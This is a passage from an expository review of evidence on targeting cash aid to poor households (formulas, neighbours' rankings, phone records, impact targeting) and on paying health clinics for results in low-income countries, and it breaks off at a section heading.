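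*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) tested several kinds of formula for identifying poor households, using data from nine African countries. The standard formulas helped screen out people who were not poor, but they also excluded many who were, which reduced the effect on poverty. Methods that focus on the poor generally did better. One of them, quantile regression, can predict a low level of consumption for households with given traits instead of the average, so it places more households below the poverty line.

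These tests treat surveyed consumption as the truth, although households also misreport what they consume. *A very poor means test?* found that, with a poverty line of $1.25 a day, accounting for this misreporting raised the number of targeting errors by 10 to 34 percent. The misreporting mattered little when a programme helped a fixed share of households, such as the poorest 30 percent, because it barely changed the ranking of households.

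### Neighbours against a formula in Indonesia

Alatas and colleagues compared a formula with neighbours' judgement in 640 Indonesian villages across three provinces. In each village they picked one neighbourhood, with 54 households on average, and randomly assigned it to one of three methods. They fixed the number of recipients in advance. Each recipient household got a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage.

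In the first group of neighbourhoods, government interviewers visited every household and applied the formula. In the second group, residents ranked all the households at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the best-off household and the other for the poorest. Residents compared the households two at a time, and the facilitator placed a card for each household on the string. In the third group, residents ranked all the households, and interviewers then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked ones.

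A separate team had already surveyed consumption in a sample of households. The researchers counted a household as poor if each member lived on less than about $2 a day, adjusted for purchasing power.

| | Formula | Neighbours' ranking | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Households above the line that got the payment | 18% | 23% | 22% |
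| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorest half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |

The neighbours' extra errors were mainly payments to households somewhat above the line. They left out about as many poor households as the formula did, and the small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. In a simulation with monthly payments of $10, the formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 percent, and the neighbours' ranking to 32.0 percent.

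Given the formula's statistical fit, a bell-curve calculation like the one above predicts that it would miss 37 percent of the poor, but it missed 52 percent. One likely reason is that neighbours tend to have similar houses and belongings, which makes them harder for the formula to tell apart than households across a whole district.

Residents were much happier with their own rankings, which drew 60 percent fewer complaints than the formula. Neighbourhood heads were also 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. Such support matters in practice. When protests broke out over the recipient lists for an earlier national cash programme, more than 2,000 Indonesian village officials refused to take part. Ranking was also cheaper, at $65 per village against $146 for the formula, or $110 against $153 including residents' time.

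A common objection to local selection is that leaders will favour their friends and relatives. To test this, the researchers randomly limited half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. The error rates were the same as in open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get the payment when residents did the ranking, whatever their income. This is evidence against favouritism, but it also means that some poor relatives of leaders probably lost out. The payment was only $3, so leaders had less to gain from cheating than they would in a programme that pays every month.

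Fatigue caused another bias. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and the facilitator presented the households in random order. Residents ranked the first households more accurately than the formula did, but their accuracy declined as the meeting went on. A shorter list might therefore make the rankings more accurate.

Residents also had a different idea of poverty. They considered a widow's household poorer than a typical household with the same consumption, and gave more weight to a family's ability to earn. Their rankings contained information about consumption that the 49 traits missed, so ignorance does not explain most of the disagreement. Some of the "errors" in the table are therefore differences of opinion about who needs help. Consumption is itself a proxy for need, and any test that uses consumption as the standard favors the formula.

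Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues also tested letting households apply for aid, in a separate report on 600 Indonesian villages, *Targeting the poor*. Applications selected poorer recipients than the formula did and cost less to administer. Better-off households may not think applying is worth the trouble, but having to apply can also deter poor people, as happened in Togo.

### Phone records in Togo

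Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions stopped many people from working. It had no register of poor households and no time to build one. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it found through the voter list, and later wanted to reach poor people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government do this in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used a satellite map to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and then used phone records to find the poorest subscribers within them.

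The researchers trained a model on a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers, matched to records from Togo's two phone companies. The programme had money for 29 percent of people in the eligible cantons, so the researchers asked how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss. They also simulated a national programme with data from an earlier household survey.

| Method | Poorest 29% missed, 100 poorest cantons | Poorest 29% missed, whole country |
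|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | no comparable data | 37% |

Phone records were the best method available to the government in the rural cantons, but choosing by occupation did slightly better nationally. In the rural comparison, the phone survey was too short to measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test as the true measure of poverty. That test captures only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption, and the phone model would probably have missed more people if judged against consumption itself.

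A proxy means test would have missed far fewer people nationally, but Togo had no up-to-date register with the data to run one. Aiken and colleagues caution that the 37 percent figure holds only for a perfectly calibrated formula, and real formulas become less accurate as they age. Phone models do too. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, which cancelled most of the advantage over choosing by area.

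Among subscribers, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But it could not score people who did not use a phone. Only 33 percent of rural women had a phone in 2018–19, compared with 71 percent of rural men. Phone sharing helped, because several SIM cards could be registered on one handset, and 77 percent of rural households had at least one phone. Applicants also needed a voter card, which between 83 and 98 percent of adults had, depending on the population estimate.

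Registration was an even bigger obstacle. About 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 percent of them succeeded, after four attempts on average, so about 29 of every 100 voters registered. If the poorest voters registered at the same rate and the model identified 47 percent of those who did, only about 14 in 100 got the cash. Among other applicants, 27 percent had no matching phone records, probably because their SIM cards were new or rarely used. If the poorest applicants lacked records as often, the number falls to about 10 in 100.

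The exclusion error of 53 percent understates how many poor people the programme missed. It comes from a survey of phone subscribers, so it omits people without phones, and it does not count those who never applied. A better model would not have reached either group.

### Accuracy and cost in Bangladesh

A newer study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compares all three methods on the same population. It uses records from every major phone company in Bangladesh, and detailed consumption surveys and neighbours' rankings for 5,000 households. The programme had to choose 22,000 of 106,000 households for payments of $300 each. The proxy means test was the most accurate method.

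But accuracy costs money, and the cost depends on how many households an agency has to screen. At $3 per household for interviews, roughly what the formula cost in Indonesia, screening 106,000 households would cost about $318,000, or 5 percent of the $6.6 million in payments. Finding the same number of recipients among 2 million households would cost $6 million, nearly as much as the aid itself. Analysing phone records costs little more for 2 million subscribers than for 100,000, so it can leave the poor with more money even though it is less accurate.

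In the November 2025 version of the study, Aiken and colleagues combined their results with data on aid programmes around the world and estimated that phone records would be the best method for up to 30 percent of countries' programmes. The charity GiveDirectly, a partner in the pilot, describes phone records more favourably, saying they matched survey-based methods and outperformed selection by the community. In the study, the proxy means test was the most accurate method.

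### Choosing the households that gain most in Kenya

All these methods try to find the poorest households. An agency that wants to do as much good as possible might instead look for the households that will gain the most from aid. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, examined how much the two groups differed in a GiveDirectly programme in western Kenya. The programme gave $1,000, in three instalments, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages.

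Nobody can observe what a household that got the money would have consumed without it, but because villages were chosen at random, the researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. They used 16 traits, such as household size, livestock and employment, to predict, for each of 4,749 households, how much each member would consume without aid and how much the household's total consumption would rise with it. They trained the models on four-fifths of the households and applied them to the remaining fifth, so a household's own result did not affect its prediction.

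Haushofer and colleagues then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption to the half with the largest predicted gains. Only about a quarter of the first group also belonged to the second. Consumption per person was 45 percent lower in the most deprived half, but the average gain in consumption was 64 percent larger in the half that gained most. Large households led by middle-aged adults tended to gain the most, while the households of young and old people were more often deprived. Some very poor households may lack the workers or business opportunities to turn a grant into a lasting income.

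The pattern varied by outcome. Gains in assets were also larger in the high-gain half, but the difference could be due to chance. There was some evidence that the most deprived households gained more on an index of food security. The researchers discount this because the index works like a per-person measure, and every household got the same sum regardless of how many people lived there.

The best choice of households depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. If a person who consumes $200 less a year than another gets 22 percent more benefit from an extra dollar, the ideal list includes 54 percent of the most deprived half and 68 percent of the half that gains most. If the poorer person gets four and a half times as much benefit, the shares are 91 and 35 percent. The second weighting is steep by economists' standards, and Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting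 only the most deprived is unattractive unless preferences are extremely redistributive. But an agency that puts the most urgent cases first might accept it.

The choice of outcome also affects which households are chosen. Semafor's *Cash transfers reduced infant mortality in Kenya, study says* (2025) reports research in which $1,000 payments from GiveDirectly to rural households with pregnant women reduced infant deaths by 48 percent. The targeting study did not measure deaths. An algorithm that ranks households by consumption gains would give low priority to a young couple expecting a child if the payment raised their consumption only a little, even if it greatly improved the child's chance of survival.

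Need and gain also do not always conflict. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no trade-off between them. They also cite a study from Malawi, where chiefs tended to give fertilizer and other farm supplies to households that could make better use of them than those a formula would have chosen. The chiefs apparently knew something about their neighbours' farms that the formula did not capture. Whether their choices were better depends on whether the aim was to grow more food or to help the poorest.

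### How little was tested amid conflict

The main trials took place in areas of Indonesia, Togo, Bangladesh and Kenya where interviewers could work. The researchers in Kenya describe their study period as one of steady growth and political stability. In Indonesia, the researchers replaced five of the 640 villages they had first selected because they could not reach households, the village head refused, or there was conflict. Few villages were replaced, but this excluded the kind that would have shown how well the methods work amid violence.

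The closest evidence comes from a few smaller studies that McBride and colleagues review. In Balkh province, Afghanistan, phone records identified the very poorest households as well as a survey-based formula did, but only among households with phones. The records did not predict wealth well in general, probably because most households there were similarly poor. In Haiti, phone records did not distinguish levels of food security among the worst-off. In Lebanon, researchers built a formula that used existing administrative records to direct aid to Syrian refugees, without a costly new household survey. Refugees from a war can therefore be easier to measure than people who stayed behind, if the authorities have registered them.

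Choosing households by expected gain may be the hardest method to use in a war zone. An agency first needs a trial to learn who gains, and such trials have mostly taken place in stable areas. Predictions based on data from western Kenya could be badly wrong where markets have closed, because a household cannot expand a shop without customers or supplies.

Neighbours' judgement needs less equipment, and residents may know who lost a harvest or a wage earner last week. But residents have to know one another and be able to speak safely. In Indonesia, residents could rank nearly everyone in 429 of the 431 neighbourhoods that held meetings. In one of the other two, the 19 households they could not rank were all lodgers in a boarding house. In a town full of newly displaced families, many more households could be strangers to their neighbours.

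## Controlled studies of paying clinics for results

In performance-based financing, a government or donor pays health facilities a quality-adjusted fee for each service they deliver. The multitask model predicts that staff will do more of what the contract rewards and may neglect the rest. Dozens of controlled studies have compared clinics on such contracts with similar clinics. They found few clear cases of neglected services, but extra money without performance pay often worked about as well.

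### How the contract works

*Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, a 2022 World Bank synthesis by de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, reports that a facility in Nigeria could earn $12 for each delivery, $1.20 for each antenatal check-up and $0.80 for each fully immunized child. A clinic with 40 deliveries, 200 antenatal check-ups and 100 fully immunized children in a quarter would earn $800, including $480 from deliveries. One delivery earns as much as fully immunizing fifteen children, each of whom needs several visits.

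Fees alone would reward a clinic for rushing, so the funder also scores quality. Supervisors visit with a checklist that covers equipment, medicines, record-keeping and sometimes how staff treat patients. In a simple version of the contract, the funder multiplies the fees by the score, so a clinic that earned $800 and scored 70 percent would receive $560. Before the funder pays, verifiers compare the clinic's claims with its registers and may visit some patients at home to confirm that they received the service.

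Clinics paid for results spend part of the money on running costs and give the rest to staff as bonuses. Staff received 25 percent of the money in a Tanzanian scheme and could receive up to 60 percent in Zambia.

In many poor countries, the health ministry hires the staff and sends the medicines, and a small clinic has no budget of its own. A contract that pays the clinic for results also gives it new money, the freedom to spend that money and more frequent supervision. Comparing clinics under these contracts with ordinary clinics therefore measures the effect of the entire package. To isolate the effect of paying for results, researchers need to compare them with clinics under direct facility financing, which have a budget and control over it but receive little or no pay for performance.

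### Services the contract does not pay for

*Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest search for neglected services. This review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, covers 59 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Of these, 42 compared performance pay with normal funding, 13 compared it with another way of providing extra money, and four made both comparisons.

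Compared with normal funding, performance pay did not consistently increase even the services it rewarded. HIV testing may have risen, but the results for vaccination and antenatal care were mixed. The quality of rewarded services may have improved, and clinics probably had more staff, medicines and working equipment.

Cochrane's *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of healthcare services*, which summarizes the review, concludes that there may be few or no unintended effects on untargeted services. Child deaths, anaemia and wasting (dangerous thinness) probably fell slightly where contracts did not target them. But the full review also found that general scores for quality of care probably fell when contracts did not reward them. The reviewers have moderate confidence in that finding but rate most of the others as low-certainty, which means that the true effects could well be substantially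 different.

Some rewarded services declined too. Where contracts paid for protecting children with bed nets, the share of children protected may have fallen, while bed net use hardly changed where contracts did not pay for it. The multitask model predicts the opposite, so other events probably influenced the results. Diaconu and colleagues suspect, for example, that vaccine supply affected the vaccination figures.

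The clearest case of neglect comes from a pilot scheme in Tanzania's Pwani region, which began in 2011 and paid for maternal and child health services but not for ordinary outpatient visits. *Effect of Paying for Performance on Utilisation, Quality, and User Costs* (Binyaruka, Patouillard and colleagues, 2015) compared 150 facilities across seven districts with the scheme and four without it. The share of women giving birth in a facility rose by about 8 percentage points more under the scheme. But outpatient visits at dispensaries, the smallest clinics, fell by about 58 a month for children under five and 91 a month for older patients, relative to dispensaries without the scheme. The model predicts this pattern when two tasks compete for the same nurse's time.

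Elsewhere, rewarded and unrewarded tasks seem to have competed less. A Malawian scheme rewarded better care during childbirth, and *Implementation of a performance-based financing scheme in Malawi and resulting externalities* reports no significant effect on the quality of antenatal care, which the scheme did not reward. A study in Rwanda by Tisamarie Sherry and colleagues found that some unrewarded services improved. One reason may be that rewarded and unrewarded services share staff and equipment. A clinic that buys a blood pressure cuff for deliveries can also use it for antenatal visits.

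Controlled studies can miss side effects that nobody planned to measure. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* closely followed six primary care facilities in Burkina Faso and found important unintended consequences, most of them undesirable. With only six facilities and no comparison group, the study cannot show how common such problems are.

Extra money can also hide neglect of unrewarded services. Suppose new funds would raise the use of one such service by 5 percentage points, but staff shift time to rewarded work, which lowers it by 3. A comparison with ordinary clinics would show a gain of 2 points and no sign of neglect, while a comparison with clinics that received the same money unconditionally would show the loss of 3. None of the studies in the Cochrane review that made the second comparison reported on such harmful side effects.

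### Care that is hard to check

Clinics can also neglect the hard-to-measure parts of a service they are rewarded for. A verifier can easily count antenatal visits, but it is much harder to check afterwards whether the nurse examined the woman properly or explained the danger signs.

De Walque and colleagues used observations of antenatal visits in five African countries to find out why care fell short. Health workers completed only about 50 to 60 percent of the steps that the World Health Organization considers essential. For up to a third of the missed steps, the worker knew what to do and had the necessary equipment, which the researchers call idle capacity. A bonus for greater effort mainly addresses these cases. For the others, staff also need training or supplies.

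In Cameroon and Nigeria, some of the largest effects of performance-based financing were on equipment and supplies, which a supervisor can check by looking at the shelves. The financing did little to reduce idle capacity, meaning care that staff were able to give but didn't. Where it had a statistically clear effect on idle capacity, idle capacity rose.

This fits the multitask model, but it doesn't show that women received less care, because idle capacity also rises when a clinic becomes better equipped. Suppose a clinic sees 100 pregnant women, has syphilis tests for 50 and tests 30, leaving 20 tests unused. Under the new contract, it buys enough tests for all 100 women and tests 40. Idle capacity has risen from 20 to 60, although ten more women were tested.

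In *Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (2021), Madhulika Khanna and colleagues found that 21 of 26 measures of care quality in Nigeria improved relative to ordinary clinics, both with performance pay and with direct facility financing. In a trial in Cameroon, performance pay increased the supply of equipment but did not affect the content of care.

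The contracts may explain part of this. Some early contracts scored only equipment and infrastructure, so clinics earned nothing for examining patients more thoroughly. Later schemes also scored clinical care. In one, in the Kyrgyz Republic, supervisors used anatomical models to train staff in the care of mothers and newborns. Clinical quality improved, but it also improved in a group of facilities that received the training without performance pay.

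### Performance pay compared with money alone

Rwanda's trial, which began in 2006, became the model for many later schemes. One group of districts received bonuses for 24 services, while the other received the same average amount unconditionally. After 23 months, the share of women giving birth in a facility had risen by 8.1 percentage points more in the bonus districts. The share of women who made four antenatal visits did not differ between the groups. Paulin Basinga and colleagues, who evaluated the trial, concluded that the bonuses had the greatest effect on services that paid well and needed little effort from staff.

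The trial had no group without extra money, so Ngo and Bauhoff (2018), in *The Medium-Run and Scale-Up Effects of Performance-Based Financing*, used survey data from nine other African countries to estimate what would have happened in Rwanda without the programme. Compared with that estimate, the share of births in facilities by early 2008 was 21 to 24 percentage points higher in districts with bonuses and 13 to 16 points higher in districts with unconditional money. The gain from unconditional money was thus nearly two-thirds as large as the gain from bonuses. The two kinds of funding worked about equally well at getting women to make four antenatal visits.

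By 2010, births in facilities had risen by another 10 to 12 points in the original bonus districts, relative to the other countries. But Rwanda was also decentralizing its government and setting public targets for local officials, and Ngo and Bauhoff could not fully separate the effects of these reforms from those of the bonuses.

Later trials were less favourable to performance pay. De Walque and colleagues pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They found that performance pay and direct facility financing both often produced better results than normal funding. Performance pay did better than direct financing only for births in facilities, even though direct financing sometimes gave clinics much less money.

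In Nigeria, clinics with performance pay received $2 for every $1 that went to clinics with direct financing. Khanna and colleagues found that births in facilities rose by 10 percentage points more with performance pay. Infant vaccination and bed net use by young children were each about 6 points lower than with direct financing, though these differences could be due to chance. Such results would be expected if staff concentrated on deliveries, which earned clinics fifteen times as much as fully immunizing a child. If so, they neglected a task that auditors could verify but that earned clinics little.

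Results look better in data reported by the clinics themselves. Sato and Belel (2020), in *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery*, used monthly clinic reports from Adamawa, one of the three Nigerian states in the programme, and found that performance pay increased most services, including antenatal visits, compared with direct financing. The trials pooled by de Walque and colleagues showed no such advantage for antenatal visits. Clinics that earn a fee per visit have a reason to record every one, so some of the increase in Adamawa may reflect better record-keeping.

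The trial in Cameroon also included a group of clinics that received closer supervision but no extra money. Compared with normal funding, performance pay increased vaccination and the use of modern contraception, but not antenatal visits or births in facilities. Many of the outcomes that improved did not differ significantly between performance pay and unconditional money.

Average gains across many programmes are modest too. Neelsen, de Walque and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Incentives to Increase Utilization of Reproductive, Maternal, and Child Health Services*, combined the results of 22 performance-based financing programmes. They also analysed voucher programmes, which pay for patients' care, and programmes that give families cash if they use health services. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. An asterisk marks gains that are unlikely to be due to chance.

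| Service | Performance-based financing | Vouchers | Conditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern contraception | 2.4* | 6.2 | no estimate |
| Four or more antenatal visits | −0.2 | 2.7 | 4.4* |
| Tetanus vaccination in pregnancy | 3.0 | no estimate | 2.4 |
| Birth in a health facility | 4.4* | 6.4* | 7.3* |
| Check-up after birth | 2.2 | 3.2* | 3.1 |
| Full childhood vaccination | 3.9* | no estimate | 5.0* |

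Cash for families increased antenatal visits more than paying clinics did, perhaps because paying clinics cannot do much for a woman who can't afford the journey. For five of the six services, the gains from paying clinics tended to be smaller in studies whose comparison group received the same amount of money, although only one of these differences was statistically clear. Neelsen and colleagues included only services that the programmes rewarded, so their averages cannot show whether other services got worse.

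### Larger gains in Tanzania

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a second Tanzanian scheme. *Does dosage matter?* (Loha, Somville and colleagues, 2026) compared eight districts of Mwanza region, which had performance-based financing from 2016, with six districts of Mara region, which did not. The researchers surveyed 150 clinics and about 3,000 households in 2016 and again in 2020. The regions were not chosen at random, but the researchers could check earlier trends for 64 outcomes, and all but four did not differ significantly between the regions.

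From 2017, the government also gave clinics in both regions direct financing. About half of this money was tied to a few indicators, such as the use of maternal health services and the supply of medicines, but none of it paid for staff bonuses. The study therefore measures what a larger scheme adds to a smaller one.

Performance-based financing improved 14 of the 24 outcomes that it rewarded directly and 22 of the 47 others. For example, waits of over an hour became less common, and more women had their blood pressure checked during childbirth. The only significant negative effect was on family planning, which the scheme rewarded. The share of women using it rose from 16 to 26 percent in Mwanza, but from 18 to 33 percent in Mara, where many more women began using contraceptive implants. This difference was no longer significant after an adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The number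 of significant gains fell from 36 to 26 when the researchers allowed for similarities among clinics in the same district.

The 22 gains among the other outcomes are weaker evidence against neglect than they seem, because the scheme indirectly rewarded many of these outcomes. Loha and colleagues link all 25 measures of communication and courtesy to antenatal care, childbirth or family planning, which the scheme paid for. A woman whom nurses treat kindly is more likely to come back, and the clinic then earns another fee.

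Coverage of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, which earned no fee, also rose by 11.8 percentage points more in Mwanza than in Mara. This may partly reflect the regions' starting points. In 2016, coverage was 81 percent in Mwanza but already 92 percent in Mara, which left Mara little room to improve. Both regions reached 98 percent.

The household survey also covered only families in which a woman had recently given birth, so it would not have shown whether nurses had less time for men with injuries or elderly people with diabetes.

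Extra money could account for much of the improvement. The scheme paid each clinic an average of about $10,700 a year, roughly twice as much as direct financing. Loha and colleagues asked the heads of clinics in Mwanza to divide coins among the scheme's features according to their importance. They gave 87 percent more coins to extra money for the clinic than to bonuses for staff. Half of the health workers there thought care would be equally good or better if the clinic received the bonus money instead.

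Staff did not respond closely to the list of fees. They could name only about half of the 14 services that earned a fee. Their bonuses depended partly on attendance, but they were no more likely to be at work than before. Loha and colleagues could not separate the effect of the money from that of the incentives, and suggest that expanding direct financing might achieve similar gains more cheaply.

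Under one part of the scheme, community health workers earned a fee for each pregnant woman they escorted to a clinic to give birth. The average number of women each worker reported escorting in three months rose from 2.5 to 11.4 in Mwanza, compared with an increase from 3.3 to 7.3 in Mara. Yet births in facilities rose no faster in Mwanza than in Mara, so the workers apparently escorted women who would have gone to a clinic anyway.

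### Trials in Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo

Two randomized trials tested performance pay in fragile countries. In Afghanistan, Cyrus Engineer and colleagues (2016) grouped all 442 primary care facilities in 11 provinces into similar pairs and randomly chose one facility in each pair to receive bonuses for maternal and child health services. About two years later, a survey of nearly 7,000 households found no significant difference in any of five services. In both groups, 56 percent of women had received antenatal care. Skilled staff attended 34 percent of births with the bonuses and 29 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

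Patients at the bonus facilities received more thorough examinations, better advice and more time with staff. This is the opposite of what happens when a contract increases the number of services at the expense of care. Many health workers did not understand the bonuses well, which may explain the weak effect on coverage. The scheme also did nothing about the costs and dangers of travel for patients.

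In Haut-Katanga, in the south-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Elise Huillery and Juliette Seban compared clinics paid by results with clinics that received fixed payments of a similar average size. The clinics paid by results cut their fees and made care easier to reach, but the number of patients did not rise, so their income from patients fell. The researchers found no sign that staff neglected services the contract did not reward.

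These trials suggest that performance pay can fail in a fragile country even if staff try harder, because staff control only part of what brings patients to a clinic. Afghanistan was at war during its trial, but the researchers compared only facilities that were open and households that interviewers could visit. The Congolese trial was in Haut-Katanga, far from the Kivu provinces, where much of the country's fighting took place.

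### The dispute over a donor fad

By the time of these trials, performance-based financing had become a large international programme. Donors and governments have invested more than $2.5 billion in it in low-income countries since the late 2000s, according to de Walque and colleagues. Critics were already calling it a donor fad by 2011, when Bruno Meessen, Agnès Soucat and Claude Sekabaraga defended it in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. They argued that critics saw it only as a way of paying clinics, when it could also set off wider reform of unresponsive and inefficient public services.

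Elisabeth Paul and colleagues renewed the criticism in 2018, in *Performance-based financing in low-income and middle-income countries: isn't it time for a rethink?* They argued that donors had rushed to spread the approach before there was good evidence that it worked, and that few countries had taken real ownership of it. In their view, it also drew money and attention away from slower reforms and could damage health systems. A group of practitioners who run such schemes in sub-Saharan Africa replied in the same journal that year. They objected to the critics' account of how the schemes worked in practice and argued for improving the schemes.

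The trials partly support both sides. Giving clinics money and control over how to spend it, which defenders consider central to the reform, improved services. Performance pay, for which the approach is named, added little in most comparisons with direct financing. De Walque and colleagues recommend keeping the budgets, autonomy and public reporting but moving away from performance pay. Their conclusion is more persuasive because the World Bank, which published it, had funded many of the schemes.

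The claim that countries did not want these schemes is harder to assess. Of the 59 studies in the Cochrane review, 23 looked at schemes funded by national governments and 11 at schemes funded by the World Bank. But the review also covers middle-income countries such as China and Argentina, which depend much less on donors than the poorest countries.

### Neglected services and neglected places

The trials suggest that clinics probably do not generally abandon unrewarded services when a contract also brings them new money and equipment. This is less certain for the care of adults, which few of the trials measured, and for contracts that redirect an existing budget without adding to it.

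Controlled studies of paying clinics for results reveal much less about neglected places, because researchers varied how clinics were paid, not how easily their results could be measured. In a typical trial, verifiers can reach every clinic that earns fees, and interviewers can reach the surrounding households. In Tanzania, clinics had to meet a minimum standard before they could earn fees, although those that fell short received a grant to help them qualify. The survey covered only households within 5 km of a clinic, where probably about 70 percent of people live. Loha and colleagues note that the effects on more remote households could be larger or smaller.

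The trials' budgets also differ from those of a funder that has to choose between places. A clinic in the comparison group kept its normal funding, and often received more. Suppose instead that a ministry has $1 million for 100 clinics and moves half of it into payments for verified results. If verifiers cannot reach 20 of the clinics, funding for each of those falls from $10,000 to $5,000, while the other 80 receive an average of $11,250. A trial among the 80 could show that the contract works very well, but it would not measure the loss to the other 20.

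Evidence on poorer patients is more relevant, but it is mixed. Diaconu and colleagues found that performance pay may increase the share of poor people who have their children vaccinated and reduce the share who use antenatal care. Compared with other forms of extra funding, it may increase family planning and births in health facilities mainly among better-off people. Contracts that adjusted payments for both quality and fairness seemed to increase the use of services the most. A funder could similarly pay remote clinics more for each service, but it would still have to verify the services there.

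## Payment records and audits: which clinics and countries earn the money

Trials of performance pay report average effects, and an average can rise while most of the money goes to clinics that were already doing well. Payment records show how schemes divide the money. In Zimbabwe, clinics near the poorest villages earned far less than those near the richest, while in a Tanzanian pilot the gap between poor and rich areas mostly closed. Audits of vaccination figures also show that some governments earned more when nobody checked their counts.

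### Bonuses in rural Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe began paying clinics for results in 2011, with World Bank support, and extended the scheme to all rural districts in 2014. Kovacs, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Who is paid in pay-for-performance?*, compared payments to 87 rural health centres from 2014 to 2016 with conditions at each clinic before the scheme reached it. They also interviewed 28 officials, programme managers and others involved. Clinics received an average of $1,694 a quarter. They could give 25% of this to staff and had to spend the rest on the building, supplies and equipment.

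Clinics near villages in the poorest fifth earned $752 less per quarter than those near villages in the richest fifth. The other fifths did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers had wealth data for only 56 of the clinics, so each group was small. They judged an area's wealth by the nearest 25 to 30 households in a national survey.

Clinics with outpatient numbers one standard deviation above the average also earned $445 more per quarter than clinics one standard deviation below it. The equivalent difference for staff numbers was $348. Distance mattered less. The clinics furthest from a provincial capital earned $94 less than the nearest ones, but earnings showed no clear pattern by distance to a district hospital.

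Kovacs and colleagues found no sign that the gaps narrowed over the two years. They compared payments in proportional terms, and the average payment rose from $603 to $2,341 a quarter, so with a constant ratio the gap in dollars would have nearly quadrupled. They call this a Matthew effect, in which early advantages lead to further ones, but the advantage in their data lasted without growing in proportional terms.

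In an interview, a district medical officer said that most staff wanted to move to a busy clinic with few colleagues, where fewer people would share the money. If they do, quiet clinics could lose staff and earn even less, widening the gap between them and busy clinics.

### Why fees favour busy clinics

Three-quarters of the money came from fees for 16 services, including $0.10 for each new outpatient. Before the scheme, the busiest clinic in the sample saw 7,909 outpatients a month and the quietest saw 148. If every visit earned the fee, the busiest would make about $2,370 a quarter from outpatients and the quietest about $44, though even the quietest needs a nurse on duty and a working refrigerator.

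As in Baker's model, the problem is what the funder pays for, and accurate registers would not fix it. Funders pay for visits partly because visits are easy to count. Kovacs and colleagues cite a review in which 83 percent of performance pay schemes in low- and middle-income countries rewarded the number of services provided.

Zimbabwe's planners had foreseen part of the problem and added a remoteness bonus based on roads, communications, population and the distance to larger hospitals. But they set it at up to 30 percent of a clinic's fees. The quality bonus was also a percentage of fees, so a clinic with few patients got little from either.

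The table compares two invented clinics. The remote one serves half as many people, and each person uses half as many services because the journey is hard. Both clinics receive a quality bonus of 25 percent of fees, about the average in Zimbabwe.

| Per quarter | Clinic near a town | Remote clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People in the area | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Fees earned per person | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Total fees | $1,600 | $400 |
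| Quality bonus | $400 | $100 |
| Remoteness bonus | none | $120 |
| Total payment | $2,000 | $620 |
| Payment per person in the area | $0.25 | $0.16 |

The maximum remoteness bonus only reduces the gap from $1,500 to $1,380. The remote clinic would need a bonus of 125 percent of its fees to receive as much per person as the other clinic. If its residents used services as often as people near the town, it would get $1,240, or 31 cents per person. The bonus can therefore make up for a small population, at least per person, but not for the income lost when the journey keeps patients away.

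Health workers disagree about what would be fair. For *Analysis of social investment in health systems reform*, Nyabani, Moyo and Mogotsi (2024) interviewed ten people involved in the scheme in Zimbabwe's Marondera district. A worker at a clinic with a large population considered the fees fair, because clinics had previously received the same amount however many people they served. A worker at a small clinic said the clinic always earned less, however good its care was, and asked for an extra subsidy. Clinics spend more on drugs and dressings when more patients come, but much of the cost of keeping a clinic open does not depend on patient numbers.

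Kovacs and colleagues suggest giving disadvantaged areas a fixed sum. This need not cost more, because the scheme already spent 6 percent of its payments on a remoteness bonus, or about $100 per clinic each quarter. If it gave all of that money to the most remote fifth of clinics, each would receive about $500, enough to bring the remote clinic in the table up to 25 cents per person. The scheme targeted its remoteness bonuses poorly, since clinics closer to a district hospital received larger ones.

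Cameroon's scheme sets each clinic's equity bonus by grading the clinic from 1 to 5, where 1 means it serves a very poor, sparse and hard-to-reach population. It also pays four times as much for delivering a poor woman's baby as for another woman's. *Examining the Implementation of the Performance-Based Financing Equity Strategy in Improving Access* (Nkangu, Little and colleagues, 2022) draws on conversations with 79 people in three districts of the Southwest region, which has had armed conflict since 2017. Clinics judged who was poor subjectively and in different ways. The main complaint was late payment, above all at private clinics. A clinic that treats poor women cheaply has to cover the cost until the bonus arrives, and the clinics with the poorest patients are likely to have the least money to do so.

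### Paying for improvement in Tanzania

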